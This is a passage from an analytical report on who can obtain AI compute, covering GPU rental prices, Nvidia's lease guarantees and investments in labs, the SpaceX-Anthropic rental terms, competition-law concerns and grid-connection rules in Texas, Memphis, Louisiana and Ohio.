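At SemiAnalysis' ratio of 24,000 chips to 50 megawatts, Nvidia's programme alone would provide about 288,000 GB300s, equal to six of the labs' 100-megawatt blocks. The effect of the export rule is harder to estimate. Сизов quotes Finn Puklowski, head of the neocloud General Compute, who thinks about a gigawatt could return to the market. Puklowski considers that a lot, but not enough to cause a glut.

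Buyers can bargain for the first time in months. They can reserve up to 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027, in a part of the market where trading had almost stopped. This counts against the lock-up view, because if that view were right, start-ups would stay shut out whatever they offered. The improvement also came from sellers other than the labs' usual suppliers, one of which depends on Nvidia's programme.

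Lower demand may also be part of the explanation. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". But researchers at Ornn and Silicon Data, which also publishes a rental index, told TechCrunch they had seen no lasting drop in demand. Ornn recorded one dip in hourly rentals when the export rule took effect. McKay points out that the indices rely mostly on neoclouds, so they reveal much less about the far larger hyperscalers.

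A fall in chip rents matters most to companies that rent chips and sell access to models. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that chip rents rose over the year while token prices fell, partly because of cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A start-up serving an open-weight model was therefore paying more for chips and charging less for its product. A company that only wanted to use AI was better off, since it could buy tokens for less. The shortage has mainly hurt smaller developers rather than the businesses that use their models.

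### Whether large clusters are still getting dearer

Musk says rents are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising, in some cases by a lot, for large, tightly linked clusters. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) also reports that SpaceX's average rent per chip is going up.

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, so a developer cannot simply combine ten small clusters in different cities. Inference is easier to divide among sites. Small clusters could therefore become plentiful while large ones stay scarce. This would help start-ups that run models for users much more than start-ups that want to train a frontier model.

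But Musk is a seller, and SpaceX gains if customers believe that large clusters are running out. It is due to collect $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic from December 2026. Musk has not published the prices behind his claim, and SpaceX's average rent could rise just because it is renting out a larger share of newer, more expensive chips. The 20,000 GB300s now on offer don't fit his account well either, because that block is four times his dividing line and buyers can negotiate over it, though he may have much larger clusters in mind.

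Musk has also publicly sought to rent GB300s to run Grok, the model made by SpaceX's AI unit (SpaceXAI, since renamed SpaceXSI), so that the company can use all of its unrented chips at the Colossus 2 site for training. He would accept only chips that are already running, with good software and physical security, according to IT之家's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026). Ready chips are evidently still hard to find, even for a company building gigawatts of its own capacity. If SpaceX succeeds, it will take capacity that smaller buyers might otherwise have rented.

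### What new labs have secured

A few young labs have obtained large amounts of compute. FutureSearch has collected what is public about them:

| Lab | Arrangement | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Pays SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300s, through 2029 | About 80 to 120 megawatts, including a second contract (estimate) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Partnership with Nvidia, March 2026 | At least one gigawatt planned |
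| Safe Superintelligence | Google Cloud as main provider since April 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Discovery Loop | Google as founding investor and cloud partner, August 2026 | Not disclosed |

Reflection AI is the most informative case because its payments are known. Its $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 chips at the hourly rate Google pays, or nearly 40,000 at the lower rate FutureSearch uses for Anthropic. Reflection signed in June 2026, when the market for shorter contracts had almost stopped, so a start-up with enough money could still get a large block by committing for several years. This supports the open-market view, but Nvidia is one of Reflection's investors, so the case does not fully test whether a company without a supplier among its shareholders could do the same.

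The other three labs in the table also have ties to a supplier, and all three had well-known founders before they had a product. Former OpenAI leaders started Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and Discovery Loop's founders include Jeff Dean, long one of Google's most senior engineers. A less prominent team with the same money might not get the same offers.

Thinking Machines announced a gigawatt of capacity, but FutureSearch's middle forecast is that it will have 0.7 gigawatts at the end of 2028, well under half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. For Ineffable Intelligence, another new lab, the forecast is 0.11 gigawatts. FutureSearch lowered its forecasts for most of these labs because start-ups are finding it harder to raise money for hardware. This suggests that a lack of money will limit them more than refusals from suppliers.

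### Universities and public bodies

The rental indices do not separate universities and public bodies from other customers, but the usual terms are awkward for them. A research group that rented 64 H100s for a year at the March 2026 price would owe about $1.3 million, with roughly $330,000 of it due in advance. A start-up can sell shares to raise the deposit, but a research group usually depends on grants, which may arrive in yearly instalments and may not cover payment in advance.

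Such a group also has little use for the five-year leases on tens of thousands of chips that sellers preferred for most of 2026. It needs small clusters for short periods, which were the hardest to find in the spring and are now the ones getting cheaper. Amp includes universities in its pool, which lets them meet minimum orders without signing a large lease of their own.

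## What labs gain from suppliers' investments and guarantees

Data-centre owners doubt that a frontier lab will keep paying rent for 20 years, much as chip owners doubt that a start-up struggling to pay the deposit on a one-year rental will pay for the full year. Labs have got round this by relying on the credit of larger companies, most of which also sell them chips or cloud capacity.

### Why a lab needs another company's credit

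Data-centre builders, like neoclouds, usually borrow against the rent they expect, so their lenders care about the tenant's finances. A fast-growing lab may still look like a bad risk, because it has a short financial history, often loses money and cannot show what its products will earn in 2045.

Even a modest yearly risk of failure adds up over a long lease. A tenant with a 5% chance of failing each year has only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years (0.95^20).

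A lender can respond by refusing, by asking for more cash at the start or by charging more interest. Suppose the builder borrows $10 billion and repays it in equal yearly amounts over 20 years:

- At 6% interest, it pays about $870 million a year.
- At 9% interest, it pays about $1.1 billion a year.

The riskier loan costs roughly $4.5 billion more over the term, and the builder will try to recover that through the rent.

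With a credit guarantee, a financially stronger company promises to pay a lab's rent if the lab does not, so the lender can rely on the stronger company's finances. The lab gets a cheaper lease, or one it could not otherwise get. The guarantor pays nothing if the lab keeps up its rent. But if the lab fails because demand for AI has collapsed, a guarantor that sells AI chips will have to pay just when its own sales are falling.

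### The Ohio guarantees

Nvidia took on this risk for OpenAI in August 2026. It guaranteed leases for an OpenAI affiliate at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that SB Energy is developing. Nvidia sets out the main terms in its August filing:

- The guarantees cover up to $105 billion in total, for leases on about 4.25 gigawatts of IT power.
- SB Energy will build the site in nine phases, each with a 20-year lease. Nvidia expects the first to be ready in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028.
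- Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease starts, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays.
- Nvidia covers defined parts of the rent and power payments, but not the full cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes.

The campus would have more than twice the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The cap is about $25 billion per gigawatt, roughly double Epoch AI's estimate for a building, its land and its utility works, partly because the cap also includes power and transmission costs.

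According to the guarantee template that Nvidia attached to the filing, the landlord, SB Energy, agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, backs SB Energy, so even a landlord with close ties to OpenAI wanted a stronger company to guarantee the lease.

If OpenAI's affiliate stops paying or becomes insolvent, the process runs roughly like this:

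1. The landlord tells Nvidia, which can make the missed payments itself and keep the lease going.
2. The landlord uses the tenant's security deposit for certain costs and pursues the tenant's parent company, which has also guaranteed the lease.
3. If the landlord still means to end the lease, Nvidia can take it over or name another company to do so. It can also have the landlord look for a new tenant or a buyer.
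4. Alternatively, Nvidia can let the lease end and pay the landlord's covered losses, up to the cap. It can put off the decision for as long as a year if it keeps paying certain costs.

OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for some losses, but Nvidia warns that it may not recover the money promptly or in full. If OpenAI became insolvent, it could hardly repay tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia's main protection is its right to take over the site or choose who does. That right would be valuable if power were still scarce.

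In return for the guarantees, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia must also approve any change to the lease, and it may choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts there. The sales at stake are larger than the guarantee. SiliconANGLE reports Nvidia's estimate that each gigawatt filled with its Vera Rubin systems brings in about $40 billion:

- 4.25 gigawatts × $40 billion = $170 billion of sales
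- $170 billion × 72% gross margin ≈ $122 billion of gross profit

That is only the first set of chips, and Nvidia expects the site to go through several upgrades over 20 years. But the calculation overstates what Nvidia gains from the guarantee, because when chips are scarce it could sell many of them to other customers. The guarantee brings extra sales only if too few other customers have buildings and power ready.

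Nvidia's obligation ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating or provides a suitable bank guarantee, but the requirement to use Nvidia's systems lasts at least 20 years under the template. Nvidia has redacted some of the terms, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could use other chips once it no longer needs Nvidia's credit.

The Ohio deal probably gives OpenAI privileged access to a site, since the landlord would not have leased it to OpenAI alone and Nvidia does not offer such guarantees on published terms. Nvidia says it helps "select customers" and will focus on "exceptional sites". But OpenAI gave up its choice of chips in return. A rival that offered Nvidia an equally large and exclusive site might get the same guarantee, and there is no public case of Nvidia refusing one.

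The smaller companies that rent out Nvidia's chips have received much less support of this kind. Nvidia guarantees up to $3.5 billion of their data-centre leases in total, one thirtieth of the Ohio cap. These guarantees run for five to seven years, and the companies have put $712 million in escrow, about 20% of the amount at risk. This gap does not prove unequal treatment, because their leases are shorter and probably cover far less capacity. But the total guaranteed for these companies barely changed between January and July 2026, while Nvidia was preparing to take on far more risk for one lab.

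### Investments, warrants and leases in another company's name

Suppliers also invest directly in their customers. Nvidia's shareholdings rose from about $40 billion in January 2026 to $99 billion in July. It spent $42 billion on shares in those six months, compared with $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. Much of the remaining increase came from rising valuations. Nvidia had promised another $25 billion, mostly due by January 2027. The $99 billion includes stakes in companies other than labs and neoclouds, such as Intel.

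Some of this money comes back to the investor. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) describes a deal in which Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The two investments could pay for half of that purchase, and Microsoft would spend part of what it received on Nvidia's chips. Analysts call such deals circular and worry that they make demand look stronger than it is.

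Other suppliers have made different bargains. A warrant, which appears in two of them, is a right to buy shares at a fixed price.

| Deal | What the customer gets | What the supplier gets |
|---|---|---|
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | Warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | OpenAI deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2023 and 2024 | $8 billion of investment | A stake, and a very large customer for its cloud and Trainium chips |
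| Google and Anthropic, up to early 2025 | About $3 billion of investment | About 14% of Anthropic without voting rights, and a large customer for its cloud and TPUs |
| Google and Fluidstack, August 2025 | Google backs up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations | Warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf, the landlord |

AMD's warrants work like a discount that grows with its share price. OpenAI earns them in stages as it deploys the chips and AMD's shares reach set prices, the highest of which is $600. If it earned them all, they would be worth:

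- 160 million shares × $600 = $96 billion
- $96 billion ÷ 6 gigawatts = $16 billion per gigawatt

A small developer could not expect an offer like this, because its order would do little to raise AMD's share price. But AMD made a similar agreement with Meta in February 2026, also for up to six gigawatts and 160 million shares. That fits the open-market view, in which buyers of the same size get about the same terms.

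A hyperscaler can support a smaller company without lending it money, as Google has done for Fluidstack, a neocloud. TeraWulf's lenders could rely on Google if Fluidstack failed to pay. Google later backed a 15-year lease on a Louisiana site that Fluidstack is developing for Anthropic.

When a hyperscaler signs the lease itself and rents the chips to a lab, the lender's position is simpler than with a guarantee because the hyperscaler owes the rent from the start. The hyperscaler also keeps control of the chips if the lab leaves or fails.

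None of the terms these companies have published promises a lab chips ahead of other customers. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest backers, yet Anthropic warned its investors that both could put their own needs first. The clearest promise of priority in a public deal favoured a supplier, Microsoft. From January to October 2025, it had the right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, so OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to supply that capacity before going elsewhere.

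The labs may still benefit from informal favour. A supplier that owns part of a lab, or has guaranteed its rent, has a reason to keep that lab running and could ship it the next chips without a written promise to do so.

### Whether other developers can get similar help

Nvidia has set up several programmes for companies without strong credit. In the largest so far, an AI cloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia agrees to rent the capacity if nobody else does, typically for six years. The cloud can then borrow against that agreement. If the cloud finds a start-up willing to pay more, it can take the capacity back from Nvidia and rent it to the start-up. Nvidia then owes less, and it receives a share of the revenue if the deal meets certain conditions.

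By July 2026 Nvidia had promised $36 billion in this way. A start-up that rents from one of these clouds can benefit from Nvidia's credit without dealing with Nvidia or signing a five-year contract. The programme is also one source of the extra chips that helped lower rents in November.

Nvidia has also signed leases worth $20 billion on data centres that it expects to hand over to other companies. These leases run for about 15 years and should start between early 2027 and early 2029. Nvidia has not named the future tenants, so some or all could be frontier labs.

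A third scheme could reach many more companies. Nvidia announced in August that Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR would set up platforms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. That would build and equip about 13 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, or closer to ten at Vera Rubin prices.

The six firms are meant to judge each project for themselves and finance it with other investors' money. Nvidia may support the residual value of some projects, meaning what the equipment will be worth when the loan or lease ends. Suppose a lender finances $1 billion of chips and fears that they will sell for only $100 million after four years. If Nvidia promises to cover any shortfall below $250 million, the lender would lose $150 million less in that case and can accept a weaker borrower.

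Nvidia's guarantees would be less of a privilege if a start-up that Nvidia turned down could get a loan on similar terms from an independent lender such as KKR. But the arrangements in August were only memorandums of understanding, and Nvidia warned that they might never become binding contracts. The lenders will also want borrowers with customers and sites, and a university or a two-year-old lab may have neither.

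The growth of neoclouds, companies that rent out computing power, is the best evidence that suppliers' support is already spreading. Nvidia's neocloud partners expected to have eight gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about three a year earlier. These partners include regional firms in Armenia, India, Malaysia and several African countries. But hyperscalers and frontier labs rent much of what neoclouds build, so only part of the additional five or so gigawatts will reach smaller customers.

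Nvidia's commitments still favour OpenAI in dollar terms. Its guarantees for AI clouds, promises to rent from them and leases for other companies total $59.5 billion, a little over half of the Ohio cap. The commitments carry different kinds of risk, and Nvidia could end up paying little on any of them. But OpenAI alone received the largest promise, while many smaller companies have to share the rest, and Nvidia reportedly paused parts of its programme for clouds within weeks.

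### Renting from a rival

Help from a supplier makes a lab more dependent on it, and the risk is clearest when the supplier runs a competing lab. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic while training its own Grok models. Under the original agreement, described in SpaceX's share-listing documents (quoted in Willison, 2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

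Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total rent for three years. But with a 90-day exit, SpaceX could count on only about $3.75 billion of the full-rate rent at any time. The companies have since added capacity to the deal, and Anthropic is due to pay $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Either side can reportedly end at least some of the leases on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

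At that rate Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as it spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic usually arranges compute 12 to 18 months in advance. If SpaceX gave 90 days' notice, Anthropic could therefore wait nine to 15 months after losing that capacity for its usual contracts to replace it. It could manage some of the shortfall by renting compute short-term, which costs more, or by serving fewer users.

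SpaceX has good reasons not to use the exit clause. It would lose $37 billion a year in rent and have to find new tenants, and other customers would be warier of depending on it. The clause also benefits Anthropic, which can leave if rents keep falling or its other sites open early.

But SpaceX also wants chips for itself. It told investors that it can use its computing capacity for Grok as well as rent it out, and Musk has since looked for outside capacity so that SpaceX can train on more of its own chips. If SpaceX decided that a training run was worth more than the rent, Anthropic would have little protection after the notice period.

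Google's contract with SpaceX reportedly also has a 90-day exit, but Google is much less exposed than Anthropic. The chips it rents from SpaceX equal less than 6% of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025, so losing them would be inconvenient. Anthropic owns very little hardware to fall back on.

This supports the landlord view more strongly than the investments do. Anthropic can pay billions of dollars a month and still lack the certainty an owner has. On the other hand, SpaceX did agree to rent to a direct competitor, and on terms that bind neither company for long.

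### How a supplier could shut out its partners' rivals

Competition lawyers worry that a supplier with a financial interest in some of its customers might refuse to sell to those customers' rivals, charge them more or deliver late. They call this input foreclosure. For it to work, the rivals must have few other places to buy, and the supplier must gain more from those customers' success than it loses in sales to the rivals.

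The second condition can be written as a simple test. Suppose Nvidia owns a share *s* of Alder, the large hypothetical developer. Turning away its small rival, Birch, would raise Alder's value by *G* and cost Nvidia a profit of *M* on the lost sale. Nvidia gains if:

*s* × *G* > *M*

If Birch's order is worth $10 billion and Nvidia's gross margin is 72%, *M* is $7.2 billion. With a 5% stake in Alder, Nvidia would gain from refusing the order only if Birch's exclusion raised Alder's value by more than $144 billion. Excluding a small rival is very unlikely to add that much, so in normal times Nvidia would do better to make the sale.

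During a shortage, however, Nvidia loses almost nothing by turning Birch away if another customer will take the chips at the same price, so *M* is close to zero. Even a small stake could then be reason enough to favour Alder. The shortage also makes favouritism hard to detect, because Nvidia cannot fill every order anyway.

Nvidia's case offers strong arguments against the theory. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which compete with one another, so helping one at the expense of another would damage its own holdings. It also wants many customers, because Google and Amazon design competing chips. Large labs can switch to those chips more easily than a start-up could. The theory therefore applies best to a small lab that Nvidia has not invested in and that competes with a lab in its portfolio.

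Exclusive sites could also let a supplier shut out its rivals. A chip designer such as AMD cannot compete to supply most of the equipment at the Ohio campus for 20 years, however good its products become. One campus is a small part of the market, and OpenAI also buys from AMD and Broadcom. But if Nvidia attached the same condition to guarantees for many labs, its rivals would have fewer large customers, and buyers would have fewer alternatives to Nvidia in the next shortage.

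### What competition authorities have done

A US Federal Trade Commission staff report from January 2025 examined an earlier set of these deals, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had together invested more than $20 billion. In return they received shares and, in some cases, part of the lab's revenue, a say in its decisions or exclusive rights. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud, and they received computing capacity at a discount.

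The staff were concerned that other developers might find it harder to get chips and skilled engineers, that the labs might find it expensive to change cloud providers, and that the cloud companies might learn sensitive technical and business information about the labs. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair three days later, dissented from part of the report.

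The discounts matter most for whether access is privileged. A lab that pays less because its supplier owns part of it may be getting a price unavailable to other buyers of the same size. But the supplier also gets shares in the lab, so the discount may be part of what it pays for them.

Two decisions in March 2025 left such partnerships in place. Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, and asked instead for advance notice of future deals.

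Competition regulators have since turned to Nvidia, which says it has received broad requests for information from those in the European Union, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea. They have asked how it allocates supply, and about its investments in and agreements with companies that develop AI models. These are the right subjects for testing both the lock-up and the landlord views. But a request for information is not an accusation, and the court cases Nvidia describes in its August filing are shareholder lawsuits about other matters.

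China's regulator has gone further, but on an issue other than Nvidia's ties to American labs. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker products, which Nvidia did to comply with American export rules. The finding concerns conditions China set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

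Regulators can demand Nvidia's private records of order dates, delivery dates and orders it refused. They could then check whether companies Nvidia has invested in received chips sooner than similar customers who ordered at the same time. Neither Nvidia nor the regulators have published such a comparison.

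## Whether large developers get grid connections that others cannot

A developer with chips, a site and a lender still needs a utility to connect the building to the grid. Utilities have less freedom than chip suppliers to choose their customers. In most of the United States, one company owns the local wires. It has to consider the connection requests it receives, and a public body approves its charges. But a developer that dislikes the company's answer can't go to another utility, and spare capacity on the wires can run out.

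A developer that requests 500 megawatts is asking for about as much power as 400,000 average American homes use. After cooling and other overheads, that would run 170,000 to 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost roughly $14 billion to $16 billion to build and equip.

### From application to power

Texas is a useful example because a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, sets out much of the process for any site that will draw more than 75 megawatts. Local utilities own the wires there, and a grid operator called ERCOT runs the network as a whole. A 500-megawatt request goes through roughly these steps:

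1. The developer applies. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* lists what the law requires, including a study fee, proof that the developer controls the land, and disclosure of backup generators and of similar requests made elsewhere.
2. Engineers study whether nearby lines and substations can carry another 500 megawatts, and which upgrades they would need.
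3. The developer waits in a queue. ERCOT used to study requests one at a time but is moving to batches.
4. The developer signs an agreement and puts up money. Under a version of the bill published by the Texas Legislature, a utility that has approved a request and received this payment must keep the capacity available for that customer.
5. The utility upgrades the network, and either the utility or the developer builds a substation at the site.
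6. The utility turns on the power, sometimes in stages.

Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid* gives an example of the last step. A developer asks for 500 megawatts by 2028, and ERCOT offers 100 megawatts at first and the rest once the lines are ready. The first 100 megawatts would run 34,000 to 40,000 GB200s, so a partial connection is very valuable to an AI company.

The wait for a grid connection varies so much by location that a national average would mean little. In Memphis, xAI received 150 megawatts about six months after the power supplier's board approved it. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Virginia, has proposed a study that would take one year, and construction would follow. In Texas, ERCOT is due to give its first batch of applicants their study results on 9 April 2027, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor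 Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*. Many of them will then have to wait for new lines.

### The Texas queue

ERCOT's queue for large customers was 438 gigawatts in June 2026, as Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. By August it had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. Texas's record hourly demand is 91.1 gigawatts. Developers cannot build most of what they have asked for, but engineers still have to work out which requests are real.

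ERCOT therefore began with about 300 projects, which it calls Batch Zero. They total roughly 200 gigawatts, still more than twice the state's record demand. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* puts the whole queue at 1,800 projects, so about 1,500 are waiting for a later batch.

On 3 August 2026 the state's governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre in the process. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) says that no project may move forward until the audit is complete. Regulators have since let ERCOT keep processing requests during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but the first 300 projects can't advance until mid-December. Developers that fail the checks or don't respond will lose their place in Batch Zero. The delay affects both large and small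 developers, though a company with sites in several states can more easily put its chips elsewhere.

A place in the queue is cheap. In March 2026 regulators proposed a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, but they dropped it from the rule they adopted in September, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. For the 500-megawatt customer:

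- Proposed fee: 500 × $50,000 = $25 million
- Study fee under the final rule: $100,000, whatever the size of the request

A developer also gets longer to use the capacity it has reserved. Regulators had proposed that a utility report unused capacity once a customer was six months behind schedule. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) explains that the final rule allows 24 months, after which the utility deducts any unpaid bills from the customer's security and returns the rest.

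The softer rule probably helps speculators more than serious builders. The sum of $25 million is about 0.2% of the cost of a 500-megawatt site, so it would hardly have stopped anyone who meant to build one. It might have discouraged a land developer with no tenant from holding a place for two years. If that developer has reserved the last capacity on a line, a start-up with money and chips has to wait behind it or buy it out. A frontier lab would face the same choice but could more easily afford the buyout.

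### xAI's substations in Memphis

Most substations lower the voltage of incoming power for a whole neighbourhood or industrial area. A dedicated substation serves one customer, who often pays for it upfront. Others can use it only if that customer leaves some capacity unused and the utility agrees to connect them.

xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, went through this process in 2024 and 2025. It chose an empty factory in a Memphis industrial park whose other tenants included a steel mill and a large gas-fired power station, so heavy electrical equipment was already nearby. Its utility was the city-owned Memphis Light, Gas and Water, or MLGW, which buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal company.

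| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | MLGW plans to raise a nearby substation to 50 megawatts by 1 August |
| November 2024 | TVA's board approves xAI's first power agreement |
| January 2025 | MLGW is still reviewing xAI's request for a second 150 megawatts |
| May 2025 | xAI is receiving the first 150 megawatts in full |
| Autumn 2025 | MLGW's target for the second 150 megawatts, if TVA approves |

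WREG, a Memphis television station, reported that the work on the existing substation cost $760,000, and Data Center Dynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee* reports that the public paid for it. xAI pledged $24 million to build the new substation, and MLGW agreed to repay the money through monthly rebates and then take ownership. xAI therefore took the risk that it might leave before it was fully repaid, but if it stayed, the utility would ultimately pay for the substation.

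MLGW also required TVA's approval, $1.7 million of improvements to a transmission line, and xAI's enrolment in a demand-response programme, in which a customer cuts its use when the grid is short of power. Once the new substation was running, xAI drew 142 megawatts from it and only 8 from the older one, so much of the capacity MLGW had added at the older site may now be free for other customers.

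xAI had to pay for another substation and further work on the transmission system to get the second 150 megawatts. MLGW's *xAI Update* (2025) still made delivery conditional on TVA's decision.

It is unclear whether xAI's connection was privileged. Six months from approval to full power is fast, and Elon Musk's prominence may have helped. But MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, said the law required the utility to study each request, and called the amount of power available "a physics problem, not a political problem", as Fortune (2025) reports. TVA's record demand, set in January 2024, was 34,577 megawatts, according to Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). xAI's first 150 megawatts equalled 0.4% of that, so the constraint was mostly the local one of delivering that much power to a single building.

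The $24 million substation was a minor expense for a company of this kind, about half of one percent of the more than $4 billion it costs to build and equip a site with a 150-megawatt connection. Any developer that could afford to fill the building with chips could have paid for the substation too. There is no public record of MLGW turning down a similar offer from a less famous company, so it is unknown whether it would have.

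xAI also got much less grid power than it wanted. Its roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents in the Memphis area at the end of 2025 would have needed about 450 megawatts before cooling, even if all of them had been as efficient as GB200s. MLGW was supplying 150 megawatts in May 2025 and hoped to reach 300 by autumn. xAI and MLGW had also discussed 1.1 gigawatts for a second site, but nobody was formally studying that request when Hardiman (2025) wrote *XAI’s second data center* for a local newspaper. xAI also relied on its own gas turbines, which it would hardly have needed if the utility could have supplied all the power it asked for.

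### Meta's contract in Louisiana

Some requests are so large that the utility needs new power stations as well as new wires. The customer and the utility then usually negotiate their own contract, and the state regulator decides whether to approve the plan.

Meta did this for its data centre in Richland Parish, a rural part of north-east Louisiana. In August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission voted four to one to let the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, build three gas-fired plants with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts to support the site. Meta's contract runs for 15 years.

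The price Meta pays and many of the other terms are confidential. The commission could examine them, but the public and Meta's competitors could not. Another developer seeking the same deal from Entergy would not know what to ask for, or whether Entergy was offering it worse terms.

Entergy says that Meta's payments will cover the cost of the plants during the contract, but a gas plant usually runs for 30 years or more. Entergy expected the three plants to cost about $3.2 billion. If it spreads that evenly over 30 years, the position when the contract ends is:

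- $3.2 billion × 15 ÷ 30 = $1.6 billion still to recover

Meta will presumably keep paying if it renews, but if it leaves, Entergy will have to find another large buyer or recover the money from its other customers. Those customers therefore bear part of the connection's long-term risk, although they can't read its terms. They also share the cost of a new transmission line.

Meta's deal with Entergy looks more like privileged access than the Memphis case does, mainly because a smaller developer could not have got the same deal. Each of the three plants produces about 750 megawatts, so a developer that wanted 500 could not have justified even one of them alone, though it might still get 500 megawatts from Entergy's existing plants. A company as large and creditworthy as Meta could perhaps negotiate something similar, which would make this a privilege of size rather than a favour to Meta. Outsiders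 cannot check whether that is so because the contract is secret.

### AEP Ohio's published terms

Under a large-load tariff, by contrast, the utility publishes one set of terms for very large customers, and any applicant who meets them gets the same deal.

Before it had a tariff, AEP Ohio faced a shortage and stopped signing new agreements with data centres in central Ohio while the state regulator considered new rules. WYSU (2025) reported that it did this to protect the grid and its other customers. Companies that had already signed kept their agreements, but no newcomer could get one during that time, however much it could pay.

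The Ohio regulator ordered the tariff on 9 July 2025 (PUCO, 2025). It adopted a settlement among AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others, and rejected a rival settlement that data-centre companies supported, according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry.

The new terms apply to new sites and expansions above 25 megawatts. A customer must pay for at least 85% of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. The earlier minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. The customer gets up to four years to build up its demand and must then pay at the full level for at least eight years.

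Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* gives the share of contracted capacity that counts in each of the first four years: 50%, 65%, 80% and 90%. The table applies the 85% minimum to those shares for the 500-megawatt customer. The dollar amounts assume an illustrative charge of $8 a month per kilowatt for use of the wires. Actual charges change over time, and the amounts exclude the cost of the electricity itself.

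| Year | Capacity that counts | Minimum the customer pays for | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 MW | 212.5 MW | $20.4 million |
| 2 | 325 MW | 276.3 MW | $26.5 million |
| 3 | 400 MW | 340 MW | $32.6 million |
| 4 | 450 MW | 382.5 MW | $36.7 million |
| 5 to 12 | 500 MW | 425 MW | $40.8 million a year |

The customer would owe at least $443 million over 12 years. At the old minimum of 65%, a full year would have cost $31.2 million instead of $40.8 million.

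A customer saves very little by leaving early. Power Magazine reports that a customer may leave five years after the build-up period if it pays 36 months of minimum charges. With a four-year build-up, the earliest exit comes at the end of year nine, when three years of the contract remain. The fee would be 3 × $40.8 million = $122 million, the same amount the customer would have paid by staying until the end.

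Customers also have to provide collateral, unless they have credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and hold more than ten times the required amount in cash. Suppose AEP Ohio wants enough collateral to cover the exit fee:

- Collateral: $122 million
- Cash needed to avoid posting it, along with the ratings: more than $1.22 billion

### Whether the terms admit only strong credit

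Google or Microsoft could easily meet that test. A frontier lab might have enough cash but lack the required credit rating, as OpenAI's need for Nvidia's guarantee at another Ohio campus suggests. If a hyperscaler contracts for the power and rents the building to a lab, nobody has to post collateral, but the lab has another landlord. The test therefore fits the landlord view better than the lock-up view.

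A developer with no credit rating can still get the connection by posting collateral. Birch, the small hypothetical developer, would have to post $122 million, less than 1% of the $14 billion that the building and chips for its 500-megawatt site would cost. If a bank guaranteed that amount for 2% a year, Birch would pay about $2.4 million annually. A young company might have to deposit the full amount in cash, which is harder, but a company that can't raise $122 million has no realistic chance of raising $14 billion.

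Most of this isn't privileged access under this report's definition, because Birch and its larger rival, Alder, pay the same rates if they offer equal security. AEP Ohio's own judgement may be an exception. AEP says data-centre owners must prove they are "financially viable", and the utility checks this before an agreement takes effect. A cautious utility could reject a two-year-old lab at this stage even if the lab had the collateral ready. Whether AEP Ohio has ever done so isn't public.

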